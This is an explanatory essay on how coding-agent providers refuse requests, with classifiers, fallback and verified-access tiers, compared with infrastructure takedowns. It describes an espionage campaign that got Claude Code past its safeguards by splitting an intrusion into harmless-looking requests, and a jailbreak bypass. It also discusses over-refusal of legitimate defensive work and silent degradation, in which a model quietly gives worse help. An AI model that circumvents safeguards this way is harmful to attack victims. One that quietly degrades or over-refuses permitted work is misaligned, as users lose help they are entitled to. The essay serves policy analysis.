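# Coding agents' refusals as private governance of software

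## What a coding agent's refusal is and why it can be called governance

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, edits, runs and tests software over many steps with little supervision. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are widely used examples. Each agent has a provider, the company that runs the underlying model and sets its rules. Providers block requests for ransomware, for instance, and also some security work that would help a defender as much as an attacker. A refusal is any outcome in which the provider's rules stop a user from getting the requested help. As agents write more of the world's software, providers' decisions about refusals begin to resemble the decisions web hosts and app stores make about what may stay online. People disagree about whether providers should hold this power at all, and about how well they use it.

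### What agents do and how much they write

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, in pursuit of a goal. The developer describes a task, and the model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running the tests. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the action and sends the result back to the model, which proposes the next action, until it reports that the task is complete. An agent told to add a feature will typically look through the code, make an edit, try to compile it, read the errors and try again while the developer does something else. One task can therefore require many calls to the provider's model, and the provider can stop any one of them.

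Nobody has measured what share of all new software comes out of this loop, though Google put the AI-generated share of its own new code at 75% in April 2026, as EconoTimes noted in *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The closest thing to a general count comes from GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, where developers propose changes through "pull requests" that someone then reviews and merges. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, or 110 million, up from 17% in March, according to company figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Rojas explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026) that this figure counts pull requests, not lines of code, and is a minimum because it includes only the agents GitHub can detect.

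Other estimates vary widely with the projects sampled. In a sample of about 128,000 GitHub projects, Robbes and colleagues estimated that 22–29% used a coding agent in February 2026, and 32–38% by the end of May. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate of 72–76% for projects created after August 2025. Many of those projects are tools for AI agents, so the estimate is probably higher than it would be for ordinary new projects. At the other extreme, *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind the old, heavily used packages that other software most depends on. In July 2026, 5.32% of commits (saved changes) in those repositories disclosed AI help, up from 0.48% in August 2025. Developers can switch off the marks that agents leave, so the true share is higher, though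 it's hard to say by how much.

Only a few companies' products account for most use of coding agents. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 83% of agent-marked output on public GitHub to Anthropic's Claude Code. That figure overstates Anthropic's share, because Claude Code signs its work by default while much of the work from rival tools is published under the developer's own name. But Rojas reports that spending is concentrated too, with two companies receiving the large majority of what businesses spend on AI coding.

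### Where a provider can withhold help

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks Claude Code to make the shop's login page more secure. The agent has to slow down password guessing, store passwords more safely, and stop anyone from running database commands through the form. The request is harmless, but it still passes several points at which Anthropic could withhold help. Other providers may arrange these points differently.

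The usage policy, nominally the first layer, sets out what customers may not do, and the later layers exist largely to enforce it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the company's safeguards staff as writing policies, influencing the model's training, testing for harmful outputs and enforcing the rules in real time.

In the most familiar kind of refusal, the model itself declines because of how it was trained. Whether it declines depends on how it interprets the request. The shop owner will probably get the safer password storage. But if the owner then asks for a script that tries ten thousand passwords, to check that the new limit works, a cautious model might refuse. The script is part of the same job, but out of context it looks like an attack.

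A classifier runs separately from the main model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defines classifiers as smaller automated systems that detect when someone asks the model (here Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026) for a restricted task, or when the model produces something harmful. According to Anthropic, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. This matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent reads a great deal that its user never typed. If the shop's repository holds a log of last year's attempted break-in, including the attacker's commands, the classifier checks the log along with the request.

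The classifier most likely wouldn't block the shop owner's request. SecurityBrief UK reported that Fable 5's classifiers don't block many defensive and general IT tasks. But Anthropic also works with a safety margin, which means it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer harmful ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a reported way around Anthropic's safeguards that, by the company's own account, involved only routine defensive work. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block that behaviour. So if the shop owner's request were blocked, it would be a false positive (a legitimate request that the provider stops), but the block might be deliberate.

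A blocked request may still get an answer, because under fallback the provider sends it to a less capable model. Security requests blocked on Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. The older model can surely harden a login page, so the owner loses little in this case, but the loss would be larger for a task that only the stronger model can do. The checks still apply after fallback, because Anthropic also runs real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet. Developers who call the model from their own programs have to request automatic fallback. Otherwise they receive a response labeled "refusal", and according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* the label is the same whether a classifier fired or the model declined. A separate field identifies the classifier. A block can also arrive in the middle of an answer, in which case the user pays for the part already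 produced, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

Anthropic originally treated requests about developing frontier language models differently. Fable 5 was to give less effective help without telling the user (silent degradation). After what the programmer Simon Willison called a "huge outcry", the company apologised and moved these requests to visible fallback. Silent degradation is the hardest form of refusal for outsiders to study or contest, because the user has no reason to think that anything happened.

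The remaining measures apply to the user rather than the request. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic may warn a user it suspects of a violation, throttle or limit the account, suspend it, or end access entirely. The company adds that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation, so the shop owner should not lose the account over one flagged password script. Ending access is by far the most severe of these refusals because it removes help with everything, including the shop's colour scheme.

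### Permission prompts and company rules

People say "the agent refused" about events that have little to do with the provider's rules. For example, before an agent deletes a folder or runs a shell command on the user's machine, the harness may stop and ask for permission. Robbes and colleagues describe this as an optional step in the loop, and a user who trusts the agent can set the harness to accept every action automatically.

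Employers and project owners also set limits on coding agents. A bank may forbid its staff's agents to touch the payments code, and many projects keep a file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with instructions and constraints for any agent that works there. An employee may find these limits as irritating as a provider's, but the owner sets them for its own project and can change them at any time.

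A provider's refusal to write code is different because neither the user nor the employer can override it. A borderline case is when a provider's classifier stops an agent from running an attack tool against the user's own test server. This is also a refusal, because the user can't lift the block by approving a permission prompt.

### When a refusal amounts to governance

Sellers often turn customers away without governing anyone. If a freelance programmer declines to build a gambling site, for example, the client can hire someone else. Two legal scholars provide much of the vocabulary for describing when a company's decision amounts to governance.

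Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law", which he developed in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), is a claim about how technology constrains people. A person can break a law and take the penalty, but software can prevent the act itself. Lessig called this kind of constraint architecture and counted it alongside law, social norms and markets as a force that regulates conduct. He worried that private companies could regulate through it without the public having a say. The layers around a coding agent contain both kinds of rule. The shop owner could break the usage policy but could only look for a way around the classifier.

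Kate Klonick's article "The New Governors" (2018) is more about the companies than the technique. Klonick studied how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter moderated what people posted, and found that they had something much like a legal system, with detailed written rules, staff trained to apply them and procedures for changing them. Nobody had elected these companies, and users had little direct means of holding them to account. The companies paid attention to users mainly because their business depended on keeping them.

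Private governance here means a company making and enforcing rules for people who did not choose them and cannot vote on them. *Expanding the debate about content moderation* (Gillespie, Aufderheide and colleagues, 2020) defines content moderation to include the detection of unacceptable content or behaviour, the response to it, and the rules, technology and appeals behind that response. Coding agents' refusals fit this definition fairly well. However, a platform usually removes a post that already exists, and other people may have seen it and can argue about the removal. A coding agent refuses before the software exists, so the user often has nothing to show anyone.

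Gillespie and colleagues also write that when one service runs on top of another, users are subject to both services' rules and have trouble telling which set has been applied to them. A developer who works in Cursor, an editor that can run other companies' models, is in roughly this position.

Scale is part of what makes a refusal governance and not just a seller's choice. Agents draft more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, and a few companies provide most of the agents. By adjusting a classifier, one of these companies can change what a very large number of people can get built, without asking any of them.

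Dependence is harder to establish than heavy use, because a developer who meets a refusal has alternatives. They can write the code by hand, switch to another provider, or run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and use without the maker's permission. The low figure for critical packages suggests that the maintainers of the most important software could still manage without agents, although undisclosed use makes this uncertain. New projects seem more dependent on agents. Robbes and colleagues put the median share of AI-assisted commits close to 30% in new projects, against about 10% in older ones, and the share was around 75% or higher in the top quarter of new projects. Writing the code by hand may not be a practical alternative for a team that has worked this way from the start. Switching providers helps only if the new provider allows what the first one refused.

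The remaining condition is that the user cannot negotiate the rules, and the contracts are evidence of this. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents from nine coding tools, including GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor and Replit, using links last checked on 12 February 2026. Two researchers read the documents independently and coded the clauses for ownership, liability, data use and delegation to automated systems. Across the nine providers, the terms give users rights in the code along with responsibility for whether it is correct and lawful. Anthropic caps its total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. Replit requires users to cover any loss it suffers from their use of the platform. Developers typically see such terms once, when they open an account.

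This is a small study, and Treude presents its findings as preliminary. The only document for Amazon's CodeWhisperer dates from 2023. The coding scheme also has no category for how a user might contest a block, so the study is evidence about who carries the risk and offers little direct evidence about refusals. One of its conclusions needs amending because Anthropic runs several classifiers, which are technical mechanisms for enforcing rules. Treude writes that the documents leave enforcement to users and their organisations, with no such mechanism, which may be a fair description of the contracts alone. Together, the contracts and classifiers make users answerable for whatever the agent produces but give them no say over where the provider makes it stop.

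Some customers do get better terms. OpenAI offers its enterprise customers some protection against legal claims over the model's output, but they lose it if they disable or ignore the relevant safety features. Anthropic runs verified-access programmes, where users can get looser safeguards for certain dual-use work after it has checked their identity and work. The shop owner could apply to one of these programmes, but Anthropic writes the criteria and decides who meets them.

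## What research on infrastructure companies shows

Web hosts, security networks and app stores were making decisions of this kind long before coding agents existed, and researchers have followed several from the first complaint to the aftermath. These companies are called infrastructure intermediaries because other services depend on them to stay available. The best-documented cases concern hateful websites, but a few concern software and are closer to what a coding agent's provider does.

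### The layers beneath a website

The small online shop from the previous section probably relies on half a dozen companies its customers have never heard of. A hosting company owns the computer that stores the shop's pages. A registrar sold the owner the web address, and the domain name system (DNS) turns that address into a number that other computers use to find the site. A certificate authority vouches that visitors have reached the real site. The digital-rights group EFF counts certificate authorities as necessary infrastructure, alongside the internet service providers that carry the traffic. Beneath those providers, the "Tier-1" networks form the backbone that connects everyone else. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) puts their number at only about 15 worldwide.

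Many sites also use a content delivery network (CDN), which keeps copies of their pages in data centres around the world and stands between the site and its visitors. A CDN speeds up loading and absorbs denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a site with requests until it stops responding. A site that many people hate probably won't go years without such an attack, as a shop might, so its CDN can matter as much to it as its host. Cloudflare is the largest CDN company. More than 20% of the web used its security services by 2022, according to Prince and Starzak in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*.

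Companies lower in this stack have less precise tools than social networks. Facebook can delete one post or suspend one user, but Ruddock and Glaser (2022) point out in *Is A Tech Company Ever Neutral?* that web hosts and domain services can often only remove whole pages or block a whole domain. Cloudflare cannot remove a single threat from a forum hosted on someone else's computer. It can only stop serving the whole forum, including the harmless threads. DNS restrictions are even less precise because they apply worldwide, and Prince and Starzak object that the most restrictive country's law would then govern everyone.

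People whom infrastructure companies refuse to serve also have fewer alternatives. Someone banned from every big social network can still start a website, as Persuasion's *The Internet's Ultimate Censors* notes, but that requires the companies that infrastructure campaigns target.

### What happened to 8chan, Parler and Kiwi Farms

8chan was a message board with very little moderation. In 2019, the gunmen in three mass shootings posted manifestos there before they attacked. After the third shooting, in El Paso, Texas, on 3 August, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, at first defended keeping the board as a customer, but the next day he decided to drop it. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, he wrote that the site was lawless and that its lawlessness had caused deaths, even if it might not have broken the letter of the law.

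Prince didn't expect 8chan to disappear when Cloudflare dropped it. "We've solved our own problem, but we haven't solved the Internet's," he wrote. Cloudflare had dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer in 2017, and a competitor had it back online shortly afterwards. 8chan had a harder time. Its registrar dropped it too, and when a new company took the site on, the firm that rented servers to that company withdrew them. 8chan stayed off the ordinary web for most of the next three months, then returned in November 2019 under the name 8kun, through a Russian host, and is still running.

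Within days of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. These decisions followed reports that rioters had used Parler to coordinate the attack. Parler went offline on 10 January and came back on 15 February. Apple readmitted the app with added content filters in May 2021, and Google readmitted it in September 2022.

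Parler reported about 15 million users before the shutdown, and estimates a year later put its active users at between 700,000 and 1 million. These numbers don't measure the same thing, and downloads had already fallen back after a surge around the November 2020 election, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the removals. A new owner closed the service in April 2023, and another reopened it by invitation a year later. Unlike the operators of 8chan, Parler changed how it moderated, at least on iPhones. Apple had leverage because most iPhone owners have no practical way to install an app that Apple won't list.

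The case with the best evidence is Kiwi Farms, a forum with a long record of harassment campaigns, many of them against transgender people. In August 2022 a member sent police in Ontario a false report that a trans activist had committed murders, and officers raided the activist's home. On 22 August the activist began a public campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum. Cloudflare responded on 31 August with the policy by Prince and Starzak, who wrote that Cloudflare should not have the power to end security services over a site's content.

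Three days later Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms. Cloudflare's *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022) attributes the reversal to threats on the forum that had escalated into an emergency over 48 hours. The company said it was acting alone because police were moving too slowly and there was no way to get a quick legal decision. It denied acting directly because of the campaign. Outsiders can't easily check this, though the company also said the campaign had helped provoke the threats.

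The Russian firm DDoS-Guard then took over Kiwi Farms' protection but dropped it on 5 September, and a third protection company, DiamWall, dropped it on 15 September. The forum was completely offline for a week. It came back on 27 September, ran for about a month, and was offline for another week in October when the Tier-1 network Zayo blocked it.

Vu and colleagues compared the forum's activity before and after 3 September, using about 10.1 million public posts they had collected dating back to 2013. Once the forum had recovered, posts and active users were at about half their earlier level. Activity on its main rival, Lolcow Farm, barely changed over the same months, so a general decline in such forums is an unlikely explanation. About 9% of members had written 80% of the posts, and roughly half of this core stayed, compared with only 13% of casual members. The publicity also attracted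 people. Traffic to the forum's addresses doubled the day after Cloudflare acted, and nearly 1,500 newcomers joined. Their posts were at first much more toxic than those of existing members.

The forum shrank by half, but the activist wanted the harassment to stop. Vu and colleagues had no data on harassment away from the forum, so nobody knows whether the people it targeted were any safer. The forum survived. Over the following months its operator bought servers, spread them across several locations and wrote a replacement for Cloudflare's protection. Yen (2025) recounts in *Cutting a Hydra's Head* that Kiwi Farms stayed up on 18 November 2025, when a failure at Cloudflare took down X and ChatGPT for several hours. Yen doesn't conclude that the removal backfired, since the forum lost readers and most sites have no operator with the skill or stubbornness to rebuild like this.

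### When companies remove software

In October 2020 GitHub took down youtube-dl, a free program that saves videos from YouTube and many other sites. The Recording Industry Association of America had sent GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that, among other things, bans tools for breaking digital locks on copyrighted work. Reporters and archivists were among the program's users. People could still download it from the project's own site, as the Freedom of the Press Foundation pointed out, but the developers had lost the place where they worked on it together.

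YouTube's player pages contain a small script that calculates a number and sends it back to YouTube to start the video. The recording industry called this a lock. EFF replied on the developers' behalf that any software able to run JavaScript could run the script, and that youtube-dl used it exactly as YouTube intended. GitHub restored the project on 16 November. *Standing up for developers* (GitHub, 2020) explains that additional information about the project had enabled the company to reverse the takedown. The developers also removed references to particular videos at GitHub's request.

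GitHub's reasoning went beyond the dispute over locks. Its policy director, Abby Vollmer, wrote that code that can access copyrighted works can also serve legitimate ends, such as preserving evidence of human rights abuses, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *GitHub Reinstates youtube-dl After RIAA Demanded Its Removal*. GitHub then rewrote its procedure for reviewing claims about such locks and set up a $1 million legal defence fund for developers, according to AlternativeTo's *GitHub restores youtube-dl repository, overhauls DMCA claim review process* (2020).

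A few months later GitHub removed more dangerous code, a proof-of-concept exploit uploaded by a security researcher named Jang. The exploit was working code that demonstrated how to attack a flaw in a product made by Microsoft, which owns GitHub. According to Vumetric's *GitHub's new policies allow removal of PoC exploits used in attacks* (2021), security researchers accused GitHub of policing legitimate research because it affected Microsoft. In *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021), GitHub then put a draft rule up for public comment until 1 June. It adopted the final version on 4 June and thanked the researchers and developers who had commented in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021).

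GitHub's rule explicitly allows dual-use code, which can serve both attackers and defenders, and says that GitHub assumes good intentions (The Hacker News, 2021). It forbids using the site to directly support an unlawful attack, for example by delivering malware to victims or running the servers that control infected machines. If people are widely abusing a dual-use project, GitHub may put the code behind a login as a last resort, or remove it where that won't work. It also promises to contact the project's owners, according to Techzine. GitHub therefore kept the power it had used against Jang, but said in advance when it would use it.

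App stores also remove software. In September 2021, Apple and Google delisted an app by supporters of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, under pressure from the Russian government (Cath and Ruddock, 2022, *One Year After the Storming of the US Capitol*). In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, after the US Justice Department asked it to. These removals are harder to get around than GitHub's. When youtube-dl disappeared from GitHub, its developers could point people to another download page, which iPhone developers generally can't do.

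### What scholars made of these decisions

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, argued in Techdirt's *The Inexorable Push For Infrastructure Moderation* (2021) that moderation tends to spread from social networks to the infrastructure that online services depend on. When large social networks tighten their rules, some users leave for services that promise to moderate less, as Parler did. Infrastructure providers, such as Apple's app store and Amazon's hosting business, then have to decide whether to carry those services. He also sees a change in how people think about online speech. In the 1990s, the dominant approach treated it as a matter of rights, and the remedy for bad speech was more speech. The newer approach resembles public health, where people weigh an individual's freedom against the harm it may cause others.

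Zittrain's other explanation is that products turned into services. The maker of a video recorder could say it had no control over what buyers did at home. A company that runs its product as a service is involved every time someone uses it, and people who think in public-health terms will ask why the company doesn't intervene.

Events have only partly supported this. A year after the essay, Tier-1 networks, which are about as far down the stack as moderation can go, were blocking Kiwi Farms, but most had stopped by January 2023. In 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, a campaign group against antisemitism, found that Cloudflare was still serving violent forums and two propaganda sites for the Islamic State. ADL's *Keeping the Lights On* also describes a neo-Nazi publisher that Cloudflare acted against after a complaint and later restored. ADL wants Cloudflare to drop more sites and chose its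 examples accordingly, but they still suggest that companies can resist the push to moderate.

Suzanne van Geuns and Corinne Cath-Speth argue in Brookings' *How hate speech reveals the invisible politics of internet infrastructure* that keeping a site online is also a choice, which an infrastructure company makes every day without anyone noticing. They compare explanations by Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince. In 2017 he called for decisions about content to be transparent and consistent. Two years later he wrote that because users don't see "conduits" like Cloudflare, these companies cannot be transparent and consistent about their policies. Cloudflare's 2022 policy, written after the article, compared the company to a telephone company, but within the week Cloudflare made an exception by blocking Kiwi Farms. This seems to strengthen van Geuns and Cath-Speth's complaint that the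 company's principles shift to suit the case.

*Content moderation through removal of service* (Looney, 2023) studied which extremist sites relied on Cloudflare and other CDNs, and how many went down after a CDN refused them. Looney concludes that researchers have underestimated these companies' role in moderation, and that it is unclear whether Cloudflare has any formal process for reviewing content before it drops a customer. Looney also writes that such sites cannot operate without DDoS protection, though Kiwi Farms has since built its own.

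Ruddock and Glaser describe a similar pattern across the industry, in which companies act after public anger and rarely cite an existing rule. GitHub's exploit policy is an exception, although GitHub wrote it only after its users complained.

### How far the comparison with coding agents holds

Zittrain's point about services applies almost exactly to coding agents. A company that sold programming tools on a disk in 1995 had no say in what its customers built with them. A coding agent calls the provider's model at every step, so the provider, like Cloudflare, can't easily claim that misuse is beyond its control.

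A coding agent's provider usually has to decide earlier than GitHub does, and with less information. GitHub removed youtube-dl after the program existed, so EFF could explain what the code did and GitHub could reverse its decision. A program that an agent refuses to write usually doesn't exist yet. GitHub can also assume good intentions partly because it can step in later, when it sees an attack that uses code from its site. Most code that an agent writes runs on machines the provider can't see. The provider can look at the conversation and the account's past requests, but it has to decide before anyone has misused the code. A provider therefore couldn't apply much of GitHub's rule as written.

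Refusals are far narrower than infrastructure removals. A provider can decline one script and help with the rest of the project, which is more like a social network deleting a post than Cloudflare dropping a forum. Under fallback, the user still gets an answer. The usual worry that infrastructure companies' tools are too blunt is therefore relevant only to account bans. But the rule behind a refusal can apply much more widely than a decision about one website. Cloudflare had years of the forum's posts to go on, while a classifier screens everyone who sends a similar request, and most of them have done nothing to attract attention.

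Executives made the famous infrastructure decisions one at a time. Prince and Starzak wrote that people asked Cloudflare thousands of times a day to stop protecting some site, and that before Kiwi Farms it had agreed twice because it found the content reprehensible. Each time, the chief executive published an explanation. Classifiers decide in real time without a person involved, and the user gets a notice at most. Van Geuns and Cath-Speth accused Cloudflare of inventing a new principle to suit the case. A classifier won't do that, but it will make mistakes that a person reading the request might have caught.

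People still decide what the classifiers block, and those decisions look more familiar. Anthropic retreated from silent degradation after users protested, much as GitHub did over exploits.

Outsiders can see much less of what a coding agent's provider does than of what an infrastructure company does. When Kiwi Farms went down, anyone could see that the site was gone, and Vu and colleagues could measure the effect to the day. A coding agent's refusal appears on one person's screen. Researchers can send their own test requests, but they can't count other people's refused requests unless the provider shares its records. The hidden part of infrastructure companies' decisions is mostly the continued service that van Geuns and Cath-Speth wrote about, while the public sees neither the requests that a coding agent's provider allows nor the ones it blocks.

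A provider's power depends heavily on how many rivals it has, which varies even among infrastructure companies. Harica, a Greek certificate authority, announced in May 2023 that it would revoke the certificates for Kiwi Farms' dark-web address, but put off the decision the next day after someone pointed out that only two companies in the world issue such certificates. Coding agents are at the other end of the range, because a developer can paste a refused request into a competitor's product within a minute, with no servers to move. Their providers therefore have less power than Apple or Cloudflare, at least over work that the second-best model can do. That power would grow if the main providers settled on the same rules. Kiwi Farms, for example, had alternatives to Cloudflare until DDoS-Guard and DiamWall made the same decision.

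Kiwi Farms is poor evidence that refusals will put off casual misusers but not determined ones, though that may be true. The forum's core members came back because they belonged to a community and had an operator who kept rebuilding the site. Somebody who wants ransomware has no such attachment and only needs to succeed once.

Infrastructure companies and coding-agent providers differ most clearly in what they contribute. Cloudflare's executives likened their work to a fire service, because a site that loses protection is open to attacks that are themselves crimes. Refusing to write a program doesn't normally expose anyone to a crime. When a provider does help, its model writes the code, so Anthropic can't disclaim a working exploit from Claude as fully as Cloudflare could disclaim the posts on 8chan, even if Anthropic's contract makes the user responsible for the exploit.

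Defensive work is the exception. If a classifier stops the shop owner from testing the new limit on password guesses, and the limit doesn't work, the shop remains vulnerable to the next person who tries ten thousand passwords. The provider has then withheld something quite like what Cloudflare sells, so the comparison to a fire service is partly apt.

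## The case for refusing dangerous code, and the rules written to do it

The case for refusing dangerous code starts from the fact that the provider's model does the work, so a provider whose agent helps with a break-in has taken part in it. OpenAI forbids customers to use its services to "facilitate cyber abuse", and it counts ordinary security work done without authorisation as abuse.

This argument doesn't depend on whether refusals reduce the number of attacks, so a provider needn't show that other providers would refuse too. But it only covers requests that the provider has reason to think are harmful. Requests within a safety margin are probably harmless, so providers need an argument about consequences to justify refusing them.

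Anthropic made a case for refusing dangerous code when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Models of this class, it wrote, can make cyberattacks "substantially easier and cheaper". It described the danger as uplift, meaning help towards serious harm that an attacker couldn't have got elsewhere, for instance from a search engine. An attacker has to study the target, find a flaw in a program, get in and move from one machine to the next, and Anthropic worries that a model can now perform several of these stages. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) noted in February that models that once completed a few lines of code could now work alone for hours or even days. If a model does most of the labour, attackers may find it worthwhile to target small companies that might not have justified a month of a skilled team's work.

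The best-known evidence that attackers want this help is a spying operation that Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) announced that the company had found and disrupted the operation. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and automated 80–90% of the intrusion work. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence".

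These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how its models and defences look, and "targeted" may include organisations the attackers never got into. Even so, the case is good evidence that capable attackers will hand most of an operation to a coding agent if they can, though poor evidence that refusals stop them, because the attackers got Claude Code to do the work despite its safeguards. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) treats GTG-1002 as a case of request segmentation, in which an attacker splits a job into small requests that each look harmless.

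A provider is unusually well placed to notice segmentation because it can see one account's requests against every victim, while each victim can see only its own network. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that operate across many requests. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research hosted by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, also lists Anthropic's misuse report for September 2026 in its entry for the GTG-1002 report (2025), with 37 labels for separate threat groups. The labels don't show how much damage any group did, but no single victim could have compiled such a list. This is an argument for watching traffic and closing accounts, which a provider could do while refusing very few individual requests. However, some of the harm may already have happened by the time a pattern is visible.

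OpenAI's case for refusing dangerous code applies only for a limited time. In February the company expected that many capable models, some of them open-weight, would soon be widely available, so it wanted defenders to have its best tools first. On this view, refusals only need to slow attackers down while defenders find and fix flaws, which works only if the refusals don't slow defenders down as well.

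### Anthropic's four categories and the safety margin

Defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories its classifiers use to sort such requests.

| Category | Two examples | What Anthropic intends on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
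| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses); writing exploits | Block until it can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Fixing known vulnerabilities; analysing security logs | Allow, apart from false positives |

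Anthropic prohibits a use when it offers far more to attackers than to defenders. The company concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software, but it bans them anyway because they can do great harm and are often used in real attacks.

The high-risk category is harder to defend because it describes work that many security professionals do routinely. A hired tester and a criminal may take exactly the same steps. They differ in who they are and who gave them permission, and a classifier can't reliably determine either from the request. The shop owner's script for trying ten thousand passwords belongs in this category, since Anthropic lists brute-force password attacks there. Fable 5's classifiers should therefore block it, even though the shop owner only wants to test their own login page.

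Anthropic aims to let Fable 5 search for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, and to stop it from finding those they can't. If another model would have found the same flaw, an attacker gains little from Fable 5, while a defender still gets a fix. The reasoning is sensible, but the rule must be awkward to apply, because nobody knows for certain how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it, and what the rule allows changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

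The published list is also an unreliable guide to what users will experience. It classes taking malware apart to see how it works as benign use, but an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warned that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described the safeguards on its generally available models as blocking "most cyber work". Anthropic had said that the categories might change, so it may have tightened its policy between July and October, or the safety margin may instead explain the difference under an unchanged policy.

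The safety margin exists because a classifier can't separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly. Broadly, it estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the provider chooses the level at which it blocks. As a made-up example, suppose that 100 of every million security requests are harmful. At one setting, the classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 harmless requests. At a more cautious setting, it catches 99 and wrongly blocks 5%, or about 50,000. The second setting stops nine more harmful requests but blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones, roughly 4,400 for each additional harmful request stopped. The extra blocking is justified if any of the nine would have shut down a hospital, but not if they would only have defaced a few hobby sites.

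Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Much of the low-risk category falls inside the margin.

A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past them will probably unlock something harmless that Anthropic had blocked out of caution. Anthropic says the reported bypass that prompted the new classifier was of this kind. In June, Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities that less capable models could also find. The classifier blocks their technique more than 99% of the time, but to close this minor gap it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic was trying to get US government restrictions on the model lifted at the time, which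 probably explains some of the caution.

### Checking who is asking

If only identity separates a tester from a criminal, a provider can try to verify who its users are. Anthropic began doing this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. The current version, Mythos 5.2, is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The two differ in their safeguards, so verified customers mainly get fewer refusals.

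In October 2026 Anthropic replaced a single level of verified access with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules.

| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
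| Specialized Access | Attack testing of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

Individuals, such as independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software, can apply only for Defense Access. They need government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. The company aims to decide these applications within two days.

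Organisations that want Red Team Access must meet more requirements, including confirming that they run background checks and control the devices their testers use. A company with its own testing team must also show a working security programme, name the team's leader, and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves the tests in advance. A firm that tests other companies' systems needs one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or recent public credit for reporting a vulnerability. A small firm with no such credential can still apply if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. A new firm may qualify fastest by reporting a vulnerability and getting public credit in its own name.

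Specialized Access is for teams that can show what they still can't do with Red Team Access, and the US government helps review those teams. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company, because Anthropic thinks Defense Access is enough for most operators of critical infrastructure.

Customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services can apply for any of the three tiers after linking their cloud account to Anthropic's verification portal. Amazon Bedrock, one of Amazon's two routes to Claude, doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags. The programme requires this review by default, so for now Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers that have an exemption from its data-retention rules. People who use Claude inside another company's coding tool can apply for Defense or Red Team Access if the tool supports the programme.

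No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. Approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems, unless Anthropic separately approves a service for clients. Enrolled customers generally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Under the October version of the rules, Anthropic is more cautious about approving firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it considers whether someone could compel a firm to share its access.

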